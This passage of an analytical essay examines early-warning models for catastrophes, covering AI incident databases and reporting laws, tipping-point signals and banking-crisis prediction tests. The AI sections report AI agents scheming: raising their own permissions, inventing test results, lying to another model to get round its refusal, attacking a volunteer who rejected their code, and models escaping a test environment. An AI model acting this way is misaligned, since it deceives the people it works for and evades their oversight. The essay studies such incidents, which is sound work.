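Several databases can also rely on the same source and share its gaps. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, so any gap in that database also appears in the tracker. News coverage favours events that are new, emotional or plainly harmful. A coding agent quietly giving itself extra permissions is none of these, but it may be more relevant to loss of control than most events that make the news.

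### Collecting incidents from social media

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to avoid relying on news reports by searching what users themselves publish. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users do not share. They collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or shock, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat.

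This produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful post, discarded 94.6% of them and left 183,420. These were posts that might contain relevant evidence, although the study's abstract calls them transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images and scored each post from 0 to 9. A post with no evidence could score at most 2. A score of 5 or more required a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an ordinary explanation had to be less plausible. A 9 required unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and hidden misbehaviour. In doubtful cases, the model had to give the lower score.

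Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice.

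Other agents raised their own access permissions or invented test results. When another model refused to transcribe a video, one coding agent got it to comply by falsely claiming that the task was meant to help people with hearing impairments. Most of the harm was limited or reversible, but there were exceptions, such as a user who lost an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic scheming, and say that incompetence alone could explain many of the more damaging cases.

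The number of incidents grew much faster than the talk about them.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI in general | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

This comparison makes it unlikely that more discussion of AI explains the whole rise, but it can't separate worse behaviour from wider use. If people gave agents 4.9 times as much work and the agents misbehaved as often per task, incidents would rise 4.9-fold. Several new agent systems came out during those five months, and users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of interactions in which an AI system could have schemed and did not, which posts on X do not contain.

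The scoring also adds uncertainty. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two experts at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. That is a good result, but real incidents were very rare in the full collection, where only one post in 205 passed. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of the 895 posts that passed would be false positives. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule out that error rate. By the rule of three, even if the test had found no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

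Voluntary posts are good evidence that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, provided the transcripts are genuine. They can also reveal behaviours that no one thought to test for, and they appear quickly. The 698 incidents run to 12 March and seem to include the email-deletion case, which the AI Incident Database recorded well after that date. But a behaviour is posted only if somebody notices it, finds it strange and is free to publish it. Company programmers often can't share their work. Users who don't realise that an AI system has deceived them won't post about it, so a warning model trained on these incidents would learn mainly from deception that failed.

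The think tank has continued the count as its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. By August 2026 it had recorded at least 1,664 incidents. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the July figure was almost double that for June, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the numbers as 306 and 158. July's rate of about 10 incidents a day was roughly the same as in the last month of the original study, which had 319 incidents. Unless the method changed, the count had halved by June and then returned to its earlier level. A series that changes this much within a few months, for unknown reasons, is a poor basis for an alarm threshold.

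### What developers know and what they must report

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has assembled a smaller and more detailed collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases from 2026 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and grades each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

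METR found 18 of these cases in its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies shared two anonymously. The remaining 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference between the two companies may reflect how much each publishes rather than how its models behave. A company that disclosed nothing would be missing from the list, and a learning algorithm that didn't correct for differences in disclosure would rate it as the safest.

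No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, but an agent that had erased its traces would be much less likely to get onto the list. METR says it can't exclude far more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught. A capable AI system could produce a small version of the anthropic shadow by erasing the evidence of an incident that people survived.

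The companies' private logs contain much more. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. These episodes cannot be compared directly with the 698 incidents from X, because the threshold for an episode may be much lower. The logs could supply what public collections lack, including the uneventful interactions needed to calculate a rate. *Signals in the Noise* concludes that outsiders cannot access many of the most informative traces, such as internal records of how software calls a model.

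An organization can keep logs without knowing which incidents they record. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Until someone finds such an incident in the logs and labels it, it counts as a negative in any training data.

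New laws will bring some of this information to governments. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. That is faster than public databases, which can take months, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider it too slow for emergencies that need a response within hours. The requirement also covers only grave outcomes, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A company would not normally have to report an agent that ignored an order to stop and deleted someone's emails.

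California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Those reports could record a precursor before anyone is harmed. But the reports are confidential, and the public gets only anonymised annual summaries, which are too coarse to train a warning model.

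Neither law requires companies to report how many interactions were harmless, and companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The duties also depend on a developer who can see what the model is doing. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that also covers openly available models, which people can run on their own computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released a worm like that, the evidence would be scattered across the infected machines, and no developer would have a central log.

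## What it means to say that each episode is unique

Better records would help little if the next catastrophe had nothing in common with earlier ones. Every crisis is unique in the trivial sense that no two involve the same people on the same day, but so is every card fraud, and fraud models work. Some differences between episodes don't affect a learning algorithm's predictions, while others make them worthless.

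### Four ways in which an episode can be new

Here x is the readings of all the indicators at one time, and y is 1 if that time belongs to a build-up and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) describes how often each combination of readings occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of a build-up given the readings. A learned early-warning model estimates P(y|x) from past data. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used, can affect P(x) or P(y|x). The indicators may also leave out relevant quantities, and y may be the wrong thing to predict.

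An episode can be unique because an indicator reaches a value it never had before. P(y|x) is unchanged, but the new x lies where P(x) was close to zero in the training data. Suppose credit growth in a hypothetical record always stayed between 0 and 20% a year. A logistic regression with log-odds z = −4 + 0.2 × growth gives a crisis probability of 50% at 20% growth. A decision tree that groups everything above 15% together gives 38%, the average for that group. The two models roughly agree within the record. At 40% growth, the regression gives 98% and the tree still gives 38%, and we cannot tell from past data which is right.

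Statisticians call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift, and often correct for it by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If a range of readings made up 1% of the old data and makes up 50% of the new, each old case in that range gets fifty times its original weight. Reweighting can't help if no old cases fall in that range. A safety team has this problem if its records only cover AI agents that worked unsupervised for up to a day and it must judge one that will work for a month.

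The relation between the indicators and the failure may also have changed, so P(y|x) differs even though x looks ordinary. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, point out that some of the banks that seemed best capitalised before 2008 failed because their capital turned out to be illusory or insufficient. A model trained on banks whose capital was real would have rated them as safe. In AI, a good score on a deception test is less reassuring once models can recognise the test and behave well only during it.

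A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), is much harder to notice than an input value never seen before. Anyone monitoring credit growth can see when it leaves its old range, but a changed P(y|x) shows up only in outcomes, which here means catastrophes. Suppose certain readings used to precede a crisis 2% of the time and now do so 10% of the time. We would need 29 independent years with those readings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crisis. At the old rate, that chance would still have been 44%, so a single crisis would be weak evidence of a change.

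Sometimes the decisive variable was never an indicator. If z is a quantity that matters but is not in the model, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) · P(z|x), summed over the values of z

A model without data on a factor z learns the average risk across the values of z, weighted by how common each value was in the past. Suppose that, when all other readings are normal, the chance of a crisis is 2% if banks hold few risky slices of structured credit and 40% if they hold many. If one banking system in twenty held many in the past, the model learns an average of 3.9%. If four in five now hold many, the true average is about 32%, but the model still gives 3.9%.

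Familiar indicators often stop working because a variable is missing. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, recorded government bonds at historical values, and Danielsson and Uthemann consider this the root of the failure. The missing variable was the bonds' market value, and when it fell, the reported figures became misleading. Something similar could happen with AI if a laboratory scores each agent separately but does not measure whether the agents can pass messages to one another. The scores could stay normal while a plan that needs many agents developed.

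Finally, the label may not cover the failure that matters. The model estimates P(y = 1|x), but the new failure is a different event y*, and P(y* = 1|x) can be high where P(y = 1|x) is low. Gabriele's label requires distressed banks and state intervention. A cyber attack that stopped payments for weeks could ruin thousands of firms without meeting that definition. A label that covers only AI systems escaping from their developer's computers would miss a loss of control in which companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems one by one until they can't take them back. Any early, minor cases of the new failure would count as negatives in the training data, so the model would learn to associate their signs with low risk.

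More varied data can help a model handle values it has not seen, and new outcomes can eventually correct it when a relation it learned has changed. But adding an indicator or rewriting a label requires knowing what is missing, and arguably nobody will know that before a crisis.

### Do crises arise where nobody is looking?

Danielsson and Uthemann say that each crisis differs from the last, and they spell out this point in an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

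1. The same deep causes (heavy borrowing, a rush for safety and opacity) lie behind almost every financial crisis since 1763.
2. These causes are too abstract to regulate. A supervisor has to write rules about particular loans, assets and accounting methods.
3. The particulars are different in each crisis.
4. If supervisors had known about the dangerous particular, they would have dealt with it, and the crisis would not have happened.
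5. Crises therefore arise where the authorities are not looking.

According to Danielsson and Uthemann, supervisors can monitor only a small part of the financial system because it is almost infinitely complex. Even if they could monitor all of it, most of the alarms would be false. For example, a supervisor who monitors 10,000 possible weak spots, with a false-alarm rate of 1% a year for each, gets about 100 false alarms a year. At one crisis every 43 years, that is about 4,300 false alarms per crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the worst crises are "uncertain" in the sense used by the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished uncertainty from risk, where probabilities can be calculated.

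The fourth premise is the weakest, because it assumes that people act on what they know. Near the peak of Japan's bubble in 1990, banks were lending more for property purchases than the property was worth, as Sornette (2009) recalls in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*. An examiner could have seen that in a loan file. Supervisors may leave a known risk alone because a boom is popular, because the industry lobbies against new rules, or because the drawbacks of acting are immediate while the benefits are invisible and come years later. An AI developer may release a model with a known weakness because a competitor is about to release its own. So some crises arise from risks that nobody is watching, and others from risks that people see but aren't willing to act on. A model trained on past cases could detect the second kind, but its warning wouldn't make anyone more willing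 to act.

The second premise is also too strong, since some precautions work even when nobody knows the details of the coming crisis. A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses whatever causes them. Suppose an extra buffer would halve the damage from a crisis. At the ordinary rate of one crisis year in 43, the buffer is worth having for a year if it costs less than 1.2% of the damage a crisis would do without it. If a general warning raises the probability to 10%, the buffer is worth up to 5%. A buffer that costs 3% therefore makes sense only while the warning lasts, and nobody needs to know where the crisis would start. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of warnings about climate tipping points, notes that if a precaution were free, people should take it and would need no warning.

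Danielsson and Uthemann could reply that the details matter again as soon as someone has to measure the buffer, as the banks with illusory capital showed. That is a good reason to distrust any single measure of strength, but it doesn't show that general fragility is undetectable. Gabriele's indicators, such as credit and house prices, measure it. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is much stronger against a model meant to name the asset or institution where the next crisis will begin.

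### Which past events count as similar?

Whether an event looks unique depends on how people describe it. The crisis of 2008 was the only one to spread through the American structured-credit market of that decade, but it was one of many that followed a boom in borrowing. People estimate how likely an event is by counting how often similar events have occurred, but every event belongs to many classes, and each class has its own frequency. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

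The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, could fit several categories. It could count as a software fault, because the test environment failed to contain the models. It also resembles an industrial accident, in which something hazardous escapes from its container. Or it could be an insider threat, because the models misused access that the company had given them. The frequencies in this table are invented, but they show how much the frequency depends on the category chosen.

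| Class | Frequency in that class | Expected per year at one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 1 serious fault per 100 releases | 0.2, with 20 releases a year |
| Industrial accident | 1 major accident per 1,000 sites a year | 0.001, with one site |
| Insider threat | 1 betrayal per 10,000 staff a year | 5, with 50,000 AI agents as staff |

The highest estimate is 5,000 times the lowest, even if each frequency is correct for its own class. The choice of class also affects which indicators to watch. An engineer would look at bug reports, a factory inspector at near misses and skipped maintenance, and a security officer at unusual access to files. People could also disagree about what to count, since 50,000 copies of one model may have the same flaw and behave more like one employee than 50,000.

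Seismologists face the same difficulty with real data. Sornette describes a dispute about whether large faults produce "characteristic" earthquakes, which are large earthquakes that occur more often than expected from the smaller ones on the same fault. Some researchers who count earthquakes along a single fault find such an excess. Others reply that the excess disappears when they count over the whole region, and that dividing the data by fault created it.

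A narrow reference class resembles the event more closely but has few members, while a broad one has many members that may have failed for different reasons. For example, the class of AI systems that had carried out a real attack on their own had one known member in July 2026. In the notation above, choosing a class means deciding which past cases have the same P(y|x) as the present one, and when there are few past cases, the data alone can't settle that. The best guide is usually whether the cases share a mechanism. If several reasonable classes give similar answers, the choice hardly matters. If their answers differ by a factor of thousands, reporting a single base rate hides most of the uncertainty.

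### A sign that might precede any collapse

Some scientists believe that a very broad class of episodes does share a mechanism. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions makes a system shift abruptly to another state, as when a clear lake turns murky after years of fertiliser runoff. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a 2026 review, says that many complex systems show "universal" signatures as they approach one. If so, a modeller could learn the warning signs from data on lakes and look for them in data on banks.

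The best-known signature is critical slowing down. Imagine a ball in a bowl that keeps getting small random pushes. While the bowl is deep, the ball quickly rolls back to the bottom. As the bowl flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and at the tipping point it doesn't return at all. If u is the distance from the bottom, a standard equation for small movements is

du = −αu dt + σ dW

Here α is the speed of return, σ is the size of the pushes, and dW stands for their randomness. Two measurable quantities follow from it:

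variance of u = σ² / (2α)

correlation between readings a time Δ apart = e^(−αΔ)

With σ and Δ both 1, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. The system swings more widely, and each reading resembles the last more closely.

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea of such signals to the physics of magnets. Ecologists began to develop it in earnest after theoretical work by Scheffer and colleagues and by Carpenter and Brock showed that rising variance could precede a sudden change in a lake. Dakos and colleagues then found rising correlation before major shifts in records of the ancient climate.

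The strongest reply to the argument from uniqueness is that the expected warning signs can be derived from the mathematics of stability, without a list of past collapses. Forecasters also don't need to know which variable is decisive, as long as it weakens the system's tendency to return to equilibrium after a disturbance and some recorded quantity responds.

In principle, the trend can be used to estimate the date of a collapse. For a fold, the most common kind of tipping point, α² falls in a straight line towards zero if conditions change steadily. If α² was 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in three successive decades, it would reach zero in another 30 years. But Du Plessis and colleagues also give the formula for a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, a tipping point at which the system begins to oscillate out of control. In that case α itself falls in a straight line, and the same three measurements would put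 the collapse about 70 years away. The forecast therefore depends on knowing what kind of tipping point lies ahead. Du Plessis and colleagues add that the trend can change if the outside pressure reverses or speeds up, or if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover.

### Dragon-kings

Sornette reaches a similar conclusion from the sizes of events. Earthquakes, forest fires and wars roughly follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes events rarer by the same factor. Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon-kings, don't belong to the same family as the small ones. He attributes them to a special process of amplification that may be visible in advance, whereas on one common view a great earthquake is just a small one that didn't stop, so nothing distinguishes it beforehand.

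His main example is the stock market. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would occur about once in four million years, yet markets have had many crashes of that size. Sornette and Johansen therefore measured whole runs of losses instead of single days. About 99% of the runs fitted one distribution, and the rest were far too large for it. Two-thirds of these outliers were crashes that followed a bubble.

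The proposed mechanism is imitation. Rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further, so the growth rate also rises. Suppose the annual growth rate is proportional to the price, at 10% when the price is 100 and 20% when it is 200. Then dp/dt = 0.001p², and a price that starts at 100 reaches infinity after ten years. A real price must stop rising before then, so the date gives an estimate of when the bubble will end. Sornette's full model adds oscillations that get faster as that date approaches.

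A version of this model uses the sounds of cracking inside rocket pressure tanks to predict when they will rupture, and Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry uses it routinely. Engineers can test as many tanks as they like, but the evidence for markets is thinner. Sornette lists four recent forecasts, three of which had ended, all successfully. In October 2007, he told a conference of investors that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008. The index fell by 20% about a month after the conference and by more than 65% over the following six months. Three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, even if the forecasts were independent and nobody selected them for their success. Sornette also stresses that the method predicts the end of a bubble, not a crash, because a bubble can end in a plateau or a slow decline.

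### Networks trained on simulated collapses

Researchers can simulate thousands of collapses and train a neural network to find the warning signs, rather than deriving them by hand. Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, describe this as learning the generic features of tipping points from large simulated datasets. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022) reports that one such network, EWSNet, correctly classified six of eight real climate records. That is encouraging, but coin tosses would get at least six of eight right 14% of the time, and the paper says that EWSNet is not a universal indicator.

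In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) trained a network called TipPFN on about 3.7 million tasks from simulated systems, some approaching a tipping point and others moving away from one or staying clear of it. The network estimates how far a system is from its tipping point. Users can also give it complete example episodes from the same system, which it uses without retraining. The table gives ranking scores, where 0.5 is chance.

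| System | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | Rising variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fold, a type used in training | 0.876 | 0.955 | 0.633 |
| Simplified model of Atlantic currents, slow change | 0.853 | 0.940 | 0.925 |
| Simplified model of Atlantic currents, fast change | 0.257 | 0.913 | 0.270 |
| Water-flea populations dying out | 0.500 | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| Real brain recordings before epileptic seizures | 0.444 | 0.506 | 0.524 |

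TipPFN did well on simulated systems it had never seen. Part of its advantage came from the simulations, where some measured variables also carried information about the outside pressure on the system. On real seizures, neither TipPFN nor any other method in the comparison did better than chance. TipPFN improved most when it was given examples, which are past episodes of the same system, but no such examples exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Its performance fell when the examples came from a different version of the system.

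Simulated examples can sometimes take the place of real ones. For the water fleas they worked even better, because Sevinchan and colleagues' simulations matched the experiment. Nobody has the equations needed to simulate an AI system slipping out of human control that closely.

### When the signs are missing or misleading

Critical slowing down occurs only when a system approaches its threshold gradually. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes distinguish three other routes to collapse, none of which produces it. A random fluctuation can push the system out of a state that is still stable. Conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up, even though it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. A single large shock from outside can also push the system into another state. A cyber attack on a payment system would be such a shock, and the release of an AI model far more capable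 than the last might be one too.

The signs can also appear without any danger of collapse. In the formula for the variance, doubling σ has the same effect as cutting α to a quarter, so a stable system under stronger shocks can look like one that is losing stability. This may happen in markets. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a 2016 study of financial meltdowns, reports rising variability beforehand but no slowing down, and concludes that the meltdowns were not critical transitions. Rising variability may still be a useful sign of risk in finance, but if the meltdowns were not critical transitions, the theory of tipping points gives no reason to expect it elsewhere. In some systems, changing conditions make the bowl narrower and steeper instead of flatter, so variance and correlation fall as the collapse approaches.

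Networks trained on simulations also have these problems. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that such networks remain prone to false alarms on systems outside their training set, and that the training data must include a representative range of harmless cases. Meeting that requirement still depends on knowing in advance what harmless conditions look like.

Measuring the trend also takes a lot of data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or correlation. Collecting 40 observations of quarterly banking data takes ten years, and a trend needs several such estimates. AI developers could record agents' behaviour every minute, but they replace their models within months, so a trend may reflect the change of model. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that reliable detection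 could be difficult even in systems that met all the theoretical assumptions behind the indicators.

Much of the historical evidence for these signs comes from systems that researchers already knew had collapsed, which can make it misleading. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but in 266 runs it died out by chance. Just before collapsing, many of these runs showed a stronger rise in variance and correlation than otherwise identical runs that survived.

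A population can die out by chance only if several bad steps follow one another. Those steps take it far from its usual size, which raises the variance, and they all go in the same direction, which raises the correlation. Boettiger and Hastings argue that this signal is not a successful warning, even though the population died out, because when the signal appeared the population was still under a strong pull back to its normal size and would probably have recovered. The prosecutor's fallacy in their title is to confuse the probability that a collapsing system shows the signal with the probability that a system showing the signal will collapse. Suppose all of 100 collapsing systems show the signal, but so do 10% of 10,000 stable ones. Then only 100 of the 1,100 systems with the signal collapse, or about 9%.

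Fitting an explicit model of an approaching tipping point avoided the error in these simulations, although Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that it always will. Repeated experiments avoid it altogether because the experimenter also sees the runs that survive, but historical cases rarely offer that comparison. Sevinchan and colleagues report that TipPFN detected hidden instability in a power grid two minutes before a blackout became apparent, but the record came from a grid that did black out. Sornette claims that such patterns preceded essentially all stock market crashes, but judging their value as warnings also requires a count of the times they appeared and no crash followed. Similarly, an investigator who reads an AI agent's logs after an incident will nearly always find something odd. To learn whether it was a warning sign, they would have to look for it in the logs of runs where nothing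 went wrong.

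## What banking crises show about learned warnings

Banking crises are the best-studied case of using learned models to warn of catastrophes from few past examples, and researchers who study them count the calm periods as well as the crises. The main studies disagree about whether machine learning helps. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers test their models, and the same testing problem can arise in any field where one catastrophe hits many places at once.

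### How often banking crises happen

The figure of one crisis year in 43 for a typical OECD country comes from Laeven and Valencia's database at the International Monetary Fund. Other lists give higher rates. *A machine learning approach to rank the determinants of banking crises* (Casabianca, Catalano and colleagues, 2022) combines that database with two others and counts 55 crises in 33 advanced economies between 1970 and 2017, or one per 29 country-years. It counts 87 in 67 emerging economies, or one per 37. The database that Bluwstein and colleagues used has 90 crises in 2,499 country-years since 1870, or one per 28.

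These lists cover different countries and periods and define a crisis differently. Laeven and Valencia look for measurable signs such as bad loans and costly government rescues. Other lists rely on historical accounts of bank runs and failures, so they include some crises that Laeven and Valencia leave out. In any of these lists, an advanced economy has only two to four crises in a century.

### A close fit to the past can be a bad sign

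Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, used quarterly data on 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016, which included 22 crises. They chose ten indicators, including credit, house prices, share prices, investment and the current account (roughly, what a country earns from abroad minus what it pays). They labelled a quarter positive if a crisis began 5 to 12 quarters later.

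The study compared logistic regression with four machine-learning methods. Two were a single decision tree and a random forest, which averages many trees. The third, nearest neighbours, finds the most similar past quarters and checks how many preceded a crisis. The fourth, a support vector machine, draws a curved boundary between positives and negatives.

The recursive, or forward-only, test ran from mid-2005 to the end of 2016. The models for early 2006 could learn only from data that ended in early 2003. Nobody could yet say whether 2004 had been a calm year or part of a build-up, because a crisis might still have been on its way.

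The table gives each model's "relative usefulness", which here is 1 minus the share of build-up quarters missed minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than always or never sounding the alarm scores 0.

| Model | Score on the data used to fit it | Score in the forward-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.511 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
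| Nearest neighbours | 0.955 | −0.062 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 |

The random forest fitted the past data almost perfectly but was useless in the test. Logistic regression fitted them worst of all the methods, but in the test it detected 45 of the 60 build-up quarters and gave false alarms in 35 of the 241 calm ones.

Beutel and colleagues explain why even a model that estimates risk perfectly can't fit the data perfectly. Suppose the true risk of a crisis is 80% in half of all periods and 20% in the other half, and a model estimates the risk in each period exactly. If it gives a warning in the riskier half, it still misses 20% of the build-ups to crises and gives false alarms in 20% of the calm periods, so it scores only 0.6. No model can do better without information that the indicators don't contain. A score of 0.99 on data like these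 is therefore a sign of overfitting.

The evidence against machine learning is still limited. Thirteen of the 22 crises came before the global crisis of 2007–2008, which leaves nine for the test, and the global crisis dominates those nine. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the nine carry about as much information as two independent crises. The study therefore shows only that logistic regression would have detected the build-up to one global crisis and that four other methods mostly would not have.

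Logistic regression also did much worse when Beutel and colleagues trained it only on data from mid-2005 onwards and tested it on the earlier crises. Its score fell to 0.273, and it missed 35% of build-up quarters and gave false alarms in 38% of calm ones. They point out that this task is very hard because the model had to predict 83% of the data from the other 17%. The poor result may also mean that the 2008 crisis is a poor guide to other crises.

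### How a random test can give away the answer

Bluwstein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about machine learning. They had 1,249 country-years from 17 countries after removing the world wars, the late 1930s, the aftermath of each crisis and years with missing data. Of these, 95 fell in the two years before one of 49 crises. The 12 indicators included credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates).

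Their main test was cross-validation with five random groups of country-years. The best model was a set of "extremely randomised trees", a relative of the random forest that chooses its dividing lines partly at random. With thresholds set so that each model caught 80% of the pre-crisis years, the trees had a false-alarm rate of 18% and logistic regression had one of 31%. (Even at 18%, nearly three alarms in four would come in years that no crisis followed, because calm years are so much more common.)

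A random test of this kind can be far too easy. In a hypothetical example, ten countries all have a crisis in 2008, so 2006 and 2007 are positive years for all of them. The only indicator is a random number assigned to each year, the same for every country. The number for 2006 is 417.

A random split puts about eight of the ten countries' records for 2006 in the training set, all of them positive. A decision tree learns to associate 417, the lottery number for 2006, with danger and correctly flags the other two countries. Its score is close to perfect, although a lottery number contains no information about banks. In a forward-only test, the tree is trained only on years before 2006, so 417 is not in its training data. If all those years were calm, the tree misses the build-up in all ten countries.

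Bluwstein and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. They took worldwide average credit growth, shuffled the values between years, and gave every country the same value in any one year. With only this meaningless indicator, the trees got a ranking score of 0.82 in the random test (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), the same score that logistic regression got with all 12 real indicators.

The researchers therefore calculated global credit growth separately for each country, as the average of all the others, so that a model could no longer identify the year from the value. A model using only this indicator then scored 0.58. But other traces of the same crisis can remain in the data, and the researchers measured their effect by restricting how the random split could divide it.

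| Records that had to stay in the same group | Ranking score of the trees |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.91 |
| Both pre-crisis years of one country's crisis (the main test) | 0.87 |
| All countries' records for the same year | 0.88 |
| Both of these | 0.77 |

With either restriction alone, the model can still learn from the crisis it is tested on. It can learn from 2006 if the test set contains only 2007 for every country, or from France's two pre-crisis years if the test set contains only Spain's. Only the last version prevents both. Most of the drop to 0.77 came from the crisis that began in 2008 in 15 of the 17 countries. A model that had not seen that crisis anywhere could not learn how much global credit growth would matter in it.

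This does not settle the argument in favour of logistic regression, because the trees beat it by at least 0.04 in all four versions.

### What remains of the disagreement

Bluwstein and colleagues also tested the models on each year from 1946 to 2016, after training them only on data that ended two years earlier.

| Model | Random test | Forward-only, 1946–2016 | Forward-only, 1946–2003 | Forward-only, 2004–2016 |
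|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.748 | 0.870 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.846 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.700 | 0.911 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.872 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.867 |

Logistic regression came close to last again, but none of the differences in the forward-only columns is statistically significant. The order also changes from column to column, with the support vector machine worst before 2004 and best after. So on the harder kind of test, the two studies contradict each other much less than their headline results suggest. One finds a clear win for logistic regression on a single global crisis, and the other finds no significant difference between the methods.

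The high scores for 2004–2016 seem inconsistent with the strict random test, where the 2008 crisis accounted for most of the models' difficulty. Part of the reason is probably that, within 2004–2016, a model only has to rank 2006 and 2007 above the quieter years around them, while in the strict test it has to rank them above calm years from across the past 140 years. The scores for 1946–2003, which range from 0.70 to 0.77, are a more realistic guide to how well these models recognise crises in general. A score of 0.77 means that a model ranks a random build-up year above a random calm year 77% of the time.

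The choice of indicators may explain some of the remaining difference. Bluwstein and colleagues found that credit growth, especially worldwide, is mostly harmless below about 3% a year, but that risk rises steeply at much higher rates. Logistic regression adds the same amount to the log-odds for every extra point of growth, so the analyst has to build in this change in slope, whereas a tree-based model learns it from the data. Beutel and colleagues did not include global credit or the yield curve among their ten indicators, so their machine-learning models may have had fewer patterns to learn.

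The number of past crises matters too. Holopainen and Sarlin also used a forward-only test, and most of their machine-learning methods beat logistic regression. Beutel and colleagues note that more than 95% of the build-up quarters in that study fell in the test period, so the first models had hardly any to learn from. In Beutel and colleagues' own study, the first models had nearly 60% of the build-up quarters to learn from.

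Casabianca and colleagues had data on far more crises, 142 in 100 countries, and in their forward-only test a machine-learning method called AdaBoost also did better than logistic regression. AdaBoost trains a series of simple models, each of which gives more weight to the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. The simpler method therefore doesn't always do better in forward-only tests. The two most important indicators were the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds and world economic growth. Both have the same value for every country in a given year, so they can help show when the danger is high but not which country is in danger.

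Finally, the result depends on which list of crises is used. Beutel and colleagues repeated their test with different data transformations, a shorter sample and a different weight on missed crises. Replacing their list of crises with Laeven and Valencia's changed the scores most, although logistic regression with all ten indicators still had the highest usefulness. They also left out crises that came entirely from abroad, reasoning that domestic indicators could not have predicted them. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a supervisor would want a warning of those crises too.

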